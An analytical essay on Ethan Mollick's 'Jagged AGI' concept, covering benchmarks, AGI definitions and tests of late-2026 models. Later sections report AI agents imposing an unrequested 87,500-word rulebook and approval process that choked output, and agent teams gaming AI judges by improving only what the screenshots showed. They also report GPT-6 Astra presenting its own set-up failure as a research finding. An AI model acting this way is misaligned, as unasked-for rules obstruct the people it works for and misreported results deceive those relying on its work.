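# Ethan Mollick's "On Jagged AGI" and the debate over uneven AI models

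## What does the essay argue?

"Jagged AGI" is Ethan Mollick's name for AI that outperforms people at enough tasks to change how they work and live, but fails often enough that people need expertise to know where to rely on it. He proposed the name on 20 April 2025 in his essay *On Jagged AGI*, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mollick wrote that he didn't know whether either model was AGI, because the term has no settled meaning, but that "Jagged AGI" was a credible description of both.

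Mollick is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and writes *One Useful Thing*, a newsletter about what AI means for work and education. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Mollick credits Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss with coining the term. He writes that everyone who uses it has human-level performance in mind, but some mean an average person's level and others an expert's, and they do not agree on how many tasks a system must master, or which ones.

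o3 differs from earlier chatbots in two ways. It is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It can also act as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as web search and code. Mollick thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as "smart" as o3 but less fully able to act as an agent, and most of the feats in his essay are o3's.

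### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The word "jagged" in the essay's title comes from "jagged frontier", a term Mollick and eight co-authors coined in 2023 for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. This boundary does not match people's sense of which tasks are difficult. The term came out of the team's experiment with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. They circulated the study as a working paper before publishing it in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026.

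In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 of the firm's consultants one of two assignments. About half had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and develop it through 18 small tasks, such as listing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The others got a business case in which they had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. Each consultant first did a similar exercise unaided, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting.

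| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, AI raised quality by about 32% on average and cut the time by a quarter. Consultants who had scored in the lower half at baseline gained most, though the upper half gained too. A larger figure for the quality gain, 40%, is still in circulation. Dell'Acqua gave that figure to the news site VentureBeat in September 2023 for its article *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds*.

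In the brand case, by contrast, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Those who had taken the prompting lesson did worse than those who hadn't, although the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones, so a manager reading them would have had little warning of the errors.

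The researchers say they deliberately designed the brand case so that consultants would excel and GPT-4 would struggle. They made the spreadsheet look complete and put the decisive details in the interviews, then pretested and revised the task until it fell outside the frontier. The experiment therefore shows that two tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides of the frontier. It does not estimate how much consulting work lay on either side, even in 2023. It also measured people working with AI, whereas Mollick's 2025 essay uses the phrase mainly for what AI can do by itself.

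### Tests made for people, and a cheese shop

Mollick begins by arguing that nobody knows how to measure how smart, creative or empathetic an AI system is, because the available tests were never very good and were designed for humans. His own group had found that rewording a question could change a model's score dramatically. He also discusses the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. It began as a thought experiment, when no machine had any hope of passing. A new paper had just reported that AI passes it, and Mollick responded that we don't really know what that means.

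Mollick relies on demonstrations. A little over a year earlier, he had asked GPT-4 for cheese shop slogans for a book. This time he gave o3 a single prompt asking for twenty slogans, criteria for choosing among them, a financial and marketing plan that took account of competitors, a logo, and a mock-up website selling five to ten cheeses. In under two minutes, o3 ranked the slogans and picked one, researched the market on the web, wrote the plans, drew the logo, and launched a demonstration site. Mollick was struck that his instructions were vague and that filling them in took common sense.

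Mollick also gave o3 a photograph and told it to "be a geo-guesser". It zoomed in on parts of the picture, searched the web and worked out where the photographer had stood, an ability that Mollick says has profound privacy implications. He also uploaded a large spreadsheet about historical machine learning systems without saying what it was, and asked o3 to figure that out and write a statistical report with graphs. It did, though he had to give it some feedback before the PDF looked right. Mollick used AI to produce the essay's background material on AGI as well. Google's Deep Research tool compiled a 26-page history of the term, and the video service HeyGen turned it into a podcast featuring a synthetic version of Mollick. He did not fully agree with what the synthetic version said.

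Like most demonstrations, this is weak evidence. Mollick chose the tasks, ran them himself and judged the results by eye. He does not compare the cheese shop's financial plan with a professional's or say whether its figures are sound. The examples do establish a change in kind from the slogans of the year before, since the model now took a loosely worded goal and carried out the intermediate steps itself.

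Mollick invites readers to repeat his prompts and adds that if the AI fails, they have met the jagged frontier. This is honest about the models' unreliability, but it also means that no single trial could count against his description, because both a success and a failure would fit the idea of a jagged AGI.

### The altered surgeon riddle

Mollick's example of a failure is a brainteaser. In the classic version, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate on the son because the boy is the surgeon's child. The listener has to work out who the surgeon is. The answer is the boy's mother, which is hard for people who assume surgeons are men to see.

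Mollick gave o3 a version of the riddle in which a boy who has been in a car accident arrives at the emergency room, and the surgeon sees him and says, "I can operate on this boy!" Asked how this is possible, o3 answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother. But this version has nothing to explain, because surgeons normally operate on patients, no parent has died, and nobody has called the boy their son.

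Mollick argues that o3 had been trained on the classic riddle so often that it gave the classic answer and failed to generalise to the new problem, "at least initially". He credits Colin Fraser, a statistician, with the idea of altering riddles in this way, and Riley Goodside with developing it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, reports that models still answered "the mother" to variants by Goodside from 2024 in which the mother is the parent who dies, or in which the text stresses that the surgeon is male.

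Larger studies support this explanation. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with different answers from the originals. The best of the eleven models tested were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they recited the stock solution. Prompts that told the models to think in a structured way reliably helped but did not close the gap.

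*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on memory. The researchers gave nine models the first 40% of each of thirty popular riddles and asked them to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve a version with the trick removed. A memorised answer getting in the way would explain this pattern, but general weakness at riddles would not.

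The problem persisted in a July 2025 study by Shelly Soffer, Eyal Klang and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and partner institutions. They explicitly stated in the surgeon riddle that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still replied that the surgeon must be his mother. Models made the same mistake in a case closer to a hospital's real work. The researchers took a familiar ethical dilemma, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child, and rewrote it so that the parents had already agreed. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

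The June 2026 results of Fascendini and colleagues cover newer models but not the surgeon riddle, so they are evidence about the type of failure, not about Mollick's example. In a typical altered riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday. In the original he also leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. The nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred human participants did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% accuracy against 50.5% on the real ones.

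The nine models varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models Mollick wrote about, fell from 94% on the originals to 47% on the altered versions. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell only from 96% to 86%, and did better than the human participants on the same altered items. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from about the same generation, fell from 98% to 35%. The researchers ran all nine without extended reasoning, the feature that was supposed to make o3 careful, so these figures probably understate what the models can do with it. Still, even under those conditions, one developer's model had largely lost the weakness by mid-2026, which makes it hard to regard the riddle as a fixed limit of language models.

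People make this kind of mistake too. *Deflating Deflationism* compares it to the Moses illusion, in which many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark say two, though the ark was Noah's. In both cases, the question triggers a learned answer before anyone has read it properly.

### The verdict

Mollick does not think the model's failure on the riddle cancels out its success with the cheese shop. The same model can solve much harder brainteasers. He describes AI as having a jagged frontier, meaning that it is unreliable at some tasks and superhuman at others.

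Mollick raises the objection that a calculator is jagged too. It multiplies faster than any human and can do nothing else, yet nobody calls it a general intelligence. He replies that AI already performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that it was not specifically trained for. The case for calling these models general therefore rests on their breadth, since even a narrow tool can be superhuman at one task.

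This is the right reply, but the riddle complicates it. Mollick distinguishes o3 from a calculator by its ability to handle tasks outside its specific training, yet o3 failed on the altered riddle, which was only a small step away from its training. Both can be true, since a model may generalise widely and still fail when a new problem closely resembles one it remembers well. But the failure can't be dismissed as a quirk about surgeons, because it involves the same ability that Mollick's comparison depends on.

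Mollick writes that he "really [doesn't] know" whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 are AGI, "[g]iven the definitional problems," in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog. He does think that people can credibly see them as a form of "Jagged AGI". By this he means that the models are "superhuman in enough areas to result in real changes" to work and life, but also fail often enough that it frequently takes a knowledgeable person to tell "where AI works and where it doesn't."

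*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis that builds on the consultant experiment, illustrates why the second half of that definition matters with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and sagging spans of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average *experienced* span is 6.8 metres. A user who cannot tolerate more than 6 would be right to stay off the bridge, even though the plain average is below that limit. A user who can see where the pylons stand can use the short spans and avoid the rest. The expertise Mollick asks for corresponds to knowing where the pylons are, and it can make a tool worth using when it otherwise would not be.

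Mollick also remarks, almost in passing, that models will probably improve and that a Jagged AGI of sufficient quality could outdo people at everything, even at the tasks where it is weak. "Weak" here means weak by the model's own standards, and a model's worst subject could in principle be better than a person's best. A model can improve overall and stay just as uneven. For example, doubling the number of pylons on Gans's bridge shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The long spans are still four times the short ones, but the experienced average is now 3.4 metres and the cautious user can walk across without looking. Gans's arithmetic assumes that improvement shortens every gap in proportion, though, and Mollick offers no evidence that it will.

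Mollick closes by asking whether reaching AGI matters. The economist Tyler Cowen had just declared o3 to be AGI while expecting little to change in the near term, and Mollick agrees that societies and organisations usually take years to absorb a new technology. But he adds that agents that can find their own way through human systems might spread much faster. He again says we don't know whether AI will cross some point that suddenly changes its place in society.

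## Can an uneven model count as AGI?

Tyler Cowen, whose view of o3 Mollick discusses at the end of his essay, was willing to call the model AGI without a definition. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released it, he wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution, in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, and suggested that AGI might be like pornography: "I know it when I see it."

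Cowen posted a follow-up the next day, which the blog New Savanna quotes in *AGI, really?* (2025). He wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He granted that it made mistakes and that people could trick it, typically with questions humans find simple (the altered surgeon riddle is one). He said he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI, but he still thought that failures on a few easy questions mattered little given such breadth.

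Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI. He summarizes the classic definition as, roughly, the ability to do anything cognitive a human can. He also complained that Cowen never explained why o3 met his bar when earlier models had not. That complaint is hard to answer, because if the test is one person's impression, nobody else can check the result, and someone unimpressed by o3 has equally good grounds for the opposite verdict.

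Marcus cited Mollick in support of his own view, writing that even Mollick had quickly acknowledged that o3 "was not really AGI, or was at best 'jagged' AGI". He was describing a comment in which Mollick had quoted Cowen, made a few days before the essay came out. The essay does not support "not really AGI", because in it Mollick expresses uncertainty rather than denying that o3 is AGI. Marcus is right that Mollick concedes the model's unreliability, which is half of Mollick's definition of jagged AGI. They largely agree that o3 is much better at some problems than at others, but disagree about what to call such a model.

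### Sums and coloured grids

Marcus cited a test by Colin Fraser, the statistician who altered the riddles. Fraser had o3 add what Marcus calls "largish two digit integers", and it got about 87% of the sums right. Marcus does not say how many sums Fraser set or whether o3 could run code, which would have made the sums trivial. The result is still a problem for Cowen's view, because most adults with pencil and paper would expect to get nearly all of them right.

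Critics also pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in early 2025. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no learned knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains that they rely on basic concepts children typically acquire before the age of four. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people without special expertise, and people averaged 60%. Two days after Mollick's essay, the foundation reported that o3 had scored about 3% at its medium reasoning setting. At the highest setting, o3 mostly timed out or failed to respond.

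That gap has closed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year and a half earlier, o3 had scored 3%. Four rival or older models in the same comparison scored between 89% and 93%. Others besides the largest companies have closed the gap too. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the winner of the foundation's 2026 competition, whose entries have to run offline, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

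So ARC-AGI-2 was good evidence that o3 fell short of people at something basic, but it is no evidence against the best current models. In September 2026, OpenAI came close to arguing that a high score on the next benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, shows that a model is AGI. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to discover the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on a 99.9% score.

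The ARC Prize foundation disagreed about what the score meant. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It credits Astra with a real advance on this measure because the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals. Marcus (2026) took much the same view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling the model impressive but saying the key question was how robust its new skill would prove.

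The score also depended on the software around the model. Astra got 99.9% when the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, but at most 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only such notes. People who argue about whether "a model" is AGI often don't say whether they mean the model alone or with its tools and memory aids.

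### Four ways to add up a profile

A capability profile lists a system's scores on many kinds of task separately. Using a profile to decide whether a model counts as AGI requires a rule for combining the scores, and different rules can give opposite answers for the same model. Suppose a model scores 180, 150, 120, 90 and 10 in five domains, where 100 is human expert level in each.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | AGI? |
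|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (180 + 150 + 120 + 90 + 10) ÷ 5 | 110 | Yes |
| Majority | Domains at 100 or above | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 10 | No |
| Capped average | (100 + 100 + 100 + 90 + 10) ÷ 5 | 80 | No |

The plain average is the worst of these rules, because one enormous strength can offset any number of failures. A calculator that scored 10,000 in arithmetic and zero in the other four domains would average 2,000 and pass easily. Nobody in the dispute openly defends this rule, but it is easy to apply without realizing it when a model's feats are spectacular.

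Cowen's position is closest to the majority rule. He stresses how many topics o3 wins on, and the simple questions that trick it don't change his verdict. Marcus's definition implies the minimum rule, since a system that must do anything cognitive a human can do is disqualified by failing in one domain. Mollick doesn't choose between the rules. His "Jagged AGI" describes a model that fails the minimum rule but does well enough by something like the majority rule, where "enough" depends on whether work and life change. He can therefore accept most of what Cowen and Marcus say about o3 and still not know whether it is AGI.

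The capped average counts any score above 100 as 100, so superhuman skill in one domain cannot make up for a gap in another. It reaches 100 only if every domain does, so with a pass mark of 100 it passes the same systems as the minimum rule. The two rules differ in how far they place a failing system from the pass mark. The model in the example scores 80 on the capped average and 10 on the minimum rule. Raising its best score from 180 to 300 would lift its plain average to 134 but would not change the other two scores.

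The result also depends heavily on how the domains are divided. If someone splits the model's weakest domain into three, each with a score of 10, the model passes in only three of seven domains. Its plain average falls to about 81 and its capped average to 60, while its minimum stays at 10. The model hasn't changed, but it no longer counts as AGI under either of the rules it met before.

The minimum rule has a problem too, because no human would pass it. A leading chemist is not also an expert lawyer, translator and composer. "Anything cognitive a human can" do could mean anything that some human can do, a standard no person has ever met, or anything that a typical human can do, which is a much lower standard. If a typical adult would score 40 in each of the five domains, the model in the example beats that adult in four of them but falls short in the fifth, so it fails even the lower standard.

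### Ten domains and a total

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and many colleagues, including Marcus, tried to settle how capable an AGI must be and in which domains. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The definition leaves out physical skills and profit, and it does not require the combined expertise of all educated people. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a threshold for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

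The ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 points, which the researchers divide among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each. A system can't earn more than 10 points in any domain, however good it is, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

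| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

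The total more than doubled in two years, but almost all the gain came from five domains: reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, vision, and hearing. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero. People rely on it without noticing when they recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, the plot of a film from last weekend, or the new balance sheet format their team agreed on this week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "amnesia", because a model that cannot store anything has to relearn its situation in every conversation.

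The researchers warn that a model's strengths can be used to work around its weaknesses and hide them, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can seem to have one if users paste everything relevant into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. This takes a lot of computation, and the researchers argue that it fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A model that misremembers facts can also look them up with a search tool, but this does not give it a memory of its own experiences.

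One objection is that a forgetful employee who keeps excellent notes may do the job as well as anyone, and few people would call the notebook a trick. By September 2026, OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra an experimental feature in its coding tool that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones. A model like that might pass some of the paper's memory tasks, since graders judge what a system can do. Yet under the paper's discussion, the notes would count as a workaround. The framework does not make clear whether the task results or the discussion should decide the score, and 10 points depend on the answer.

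A deeper objection concerns the choice of domains. The theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and a language model's abilities may not be related in the same way. A person who can do calculus can almost certainly remember a grocery list, but GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for remembering the list. Mollick's complaint that the available tests were made for humans applies here too. The researchers can reply that human abilities are the right ones to test because they set out to compare AI with people. That justifies using the ten domains as a checklist, but it doesn't show that a high score on a human test predicts the same things in a machine as in a person.

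The paper acknowledges that its list is not exhaustive, that its sample questions are tied to English, and that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices. GPT-5's total depends heavily on those weights, because it scores 36 out of 40 points (90%) on knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning but 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six domains. Someone who cares mainly about text-based office work could defend a total much closer to 90%, and might question why a domain that includes reaction times and mouse control counts as much as reasoning. The hearing requirement is also odd, since a deaf professor would lose points. But no weighting that gives every domain some weight would bring GPT-5 to 100%, because it falls short in eight of the ten.

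Hendrycks and colleagues are also uneasy about their own total. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is an argument for the minimum rule, but they add up the scores instead. They point out that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired in practice. They sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, so they don't think 57%, the number people quote most often from the paper, should be reported alone.

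### Is the term still worth using?

Milan, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued soon after Cowen's post that "AGI" is too poorly specified to be useful, because AI is already superhuman at many things and far below human level at many others. Milan's correspondent Andrew Conner compared this to the industrial revolution. A Victorian might have looked forward to an "artificial general machine", but today machines dig far better than people, dishwashers do about as well as people and save time, and sewing still needs human hands. Conner considers it meaningless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks, and he thinks the same goes for AI and thinking.

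The analogy counts against naming 16 April, or any other date, as the day AGI arrived. If AI abilities pass the human level one at a time over many years, the date depends on which rule we choose for calling a model AGI. The term still has meaning, just as "bald" does even though nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald. A calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that matched human experts at every intellectual task clearly would be. Because abilities are so uneven, a very wide range of systems between those two is open to dispute, including o3.

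Conner himself thinks it is meaningful to say that AI is "better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks", and to plan for it, even if nobody notices the day it becomes true. The stricter version, expert level at all tasks, is clearer still, and AI demonstrably hasn't reached it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two leading ones, real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. One organisation's tasks can't show how common such failures are, but one clear failure is enough to show that a model doesn't meet a standard covering all tasks. Confirming that a system had met it would be far harder, because someone would have to test the system on every task.

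A shared definition would not end the argument about AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, such as AI that can do "most economically valuable work" and machines that outperform people at every task. But they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on what the term means.

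The strict standard also has a practical drawback. Under it, o3, which scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 95%, are both "not AGI", so anyone who wants to know what changed has to look at their capability profiles.

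## How uneven are the models of late 2026, and in what way?

On 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) asked again in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether AI had become AGI. This time he defined AGI, for the purposes of the essay, as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. The definition is fairly lenient, since a model could do worse than experts at many tasks and still meet it.

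Mollick, who had used Fable extensively before its launch, concludes that it is "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important areas within many tasks. But he says the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (invented facts), which makes it harder to describe. A careful reader could see that o3 had got the altered surgeon riddle wrong, while the faults Mollick finds in Fable take longer to notice.

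### A business, a poetry course and a 182-page paper

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter-like service, Prebid Brief, that would tell equipment salespeople, before bidding opened, which park and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed this in at the end of a semester.

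Fable estimated its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. When it asked permission to start sending records requests to local governments, Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead, because he worried that it would charge customers for something poor. So he doesn't know whether it could have run the business. He suspects he could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week, far more than 20 minutes a month.

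He also asked Fable to recreate a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, and to make it fun. The course had 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works and annotated the poems with Auden's own published remarks. Other agents criticised the wording and checked the facts. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months. Neither he nor the other AI models he used to check the work found any major errors.

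The first version, though, was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. He wonders whether he was seeing a weakness, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. A difference in taste doesn't easily explain the joyless first version, because he had asked for something fun.

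Fable's research paper on entrepreneurship had a similar flaw. It was 182 pages long, and Fable had answered every criticism by adding another round of analysis and deleted nothing. Still, Mollick's first impression was that the paper exceeded what he would expect of a second-year doctoral student, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the research "actually interesting and useful".

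### The agents' rulebook

The largest project was a collection of 3D worlds that agents drew entirely with code. In one, a mile-long zip opens down a valley made of denim. Mollick asked for agents to do the artwork, write the code and judge the results, and 新智元 reports that they made 328 worlds in the first two days. The quality varied, and the teams kept repeating one another. Three teams separately made a cyclone of animals, using reindeer, manta rays and storks respectively. Mollick told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had.

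The agents required each revised world to beat the old version in a blind vote by AI judges, who compared 12 screenshots. The teams soon learned to work on whatever the screenshots showed, so the lead agent banned the practice and set stricter rules. By the next morning, the agents had an 84-section rulebook that Mollick had never asked for. They added a rule for each new problem and never removed one. Twelve days later, the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, about the length of a novel, and reading it filled a large part of an agent's context window.

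To release a new world, a team now had to get the idea approved, satisfy three AI judges and have the code checked against the whole rulebook, which took about a day. Output had fallen from hundreds of new worlds a day to about ten. Part of that drop came from Mollick telling the agents to stop building, but he hadn't asked for the approval process. He had Fable assemble a separate team to review the procedure, as a company might hire consultants. 新智元 says the team's report was too long and dense for him to read closely. The team's plan seems to have worked anyway, since output rose above 30 worlds a day and most of the quality checks stayed in place.

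Mollick has seen the same habits in good organisations, and he remarks that if creating a bureaucracy rules out general intelligence, many people would fail too. He criticises Fable for not recognising the problem. Nearly every project had critics, fact-checkers or judges, but they only found faults and patched them. None checked whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to. 新智元 reports that he considers knowing when your own work isn't good enough a large part of expertise. He accepts some of the blame, because the rulebook began with his vague instruction.

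More checking of the same kind would not have helped, because the fault was in the rules and the paper's extra analyses taken together. Each rule addressed a real problem and each extra analysis addressed a real criticism, so a checker who looked at them one at a time could reasonably have approved them all.

### What one tester can show

A successful demonstration proves that a model can do something. Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this, yet Fable worked out how to control the keys, knob and joystick and wrote six games that ran on the first try. But he doesn't report how often Fable would succeed at similar tasks, and he picked the projects and judged most of the results himself, as he had in April 2025. The evidence of failures is limited in the same way. One rulebook, produced after one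 vague instruction, shows that agents can hamper themselves in this way, but not how often they do.

These results are also harder for readers to check than the earlier ones. In 2025, Mollick could invite readers to repeat his prompts, but the 3D worlds took about 25,000 agent tasks, by Claude's own estimate. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstrations convincing on the fair assumption that Mollick was honest, but could not test them because he could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time. Projects this ambitious are also weak evidence about ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 will not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5, Anthropic's earlier model.

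### Two-thirds of the job

Tests with a marking scheme avoid some of these problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

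A score of 65% is still a failure. Epoch could hand the task over at 100%, but it would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. The models may also be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. For instance, they could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

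GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text each could process or produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Astra's error resembles what Mollick saw in Fable, in that the model completed the steps without checking whether the result made sense.

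The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded with information that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one.

The 65% excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1's first attempt was usually good enough. Epoch has since automated part of that work. A test that drops tasks as models master them will always make the models look further from doing the job than they are. Still, when Hong retested in November, none of the six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index combining many benchmarks.

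Results from freelance work support the same conclusion. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work on real paid projects, from architecture to video animation, with what a professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The professional's work was still better on more than four projects in five.

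The models also differ in where they are weak. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separated the scores by field, and Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering, so a programmer who chose a model by its overall rank could easily choose the wrong one.

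### Easy questions, asked more than once

Office work is hard to mark because much of it involves taste. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that have one right answer and that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

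The 544 questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on a single try. On that measure, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got a whole family right across repeated tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

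The drop came from inconsistency rather than lack of ability. When one success in four tries was enough, all five models scored 100% on the families, so no family was wholly beyond any of them.

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two main kinds, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual mistakes were common partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but the models also went wrong at least about twice as often on those questions as on text-only ones. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has miscounted objects reasons from the wrong number.

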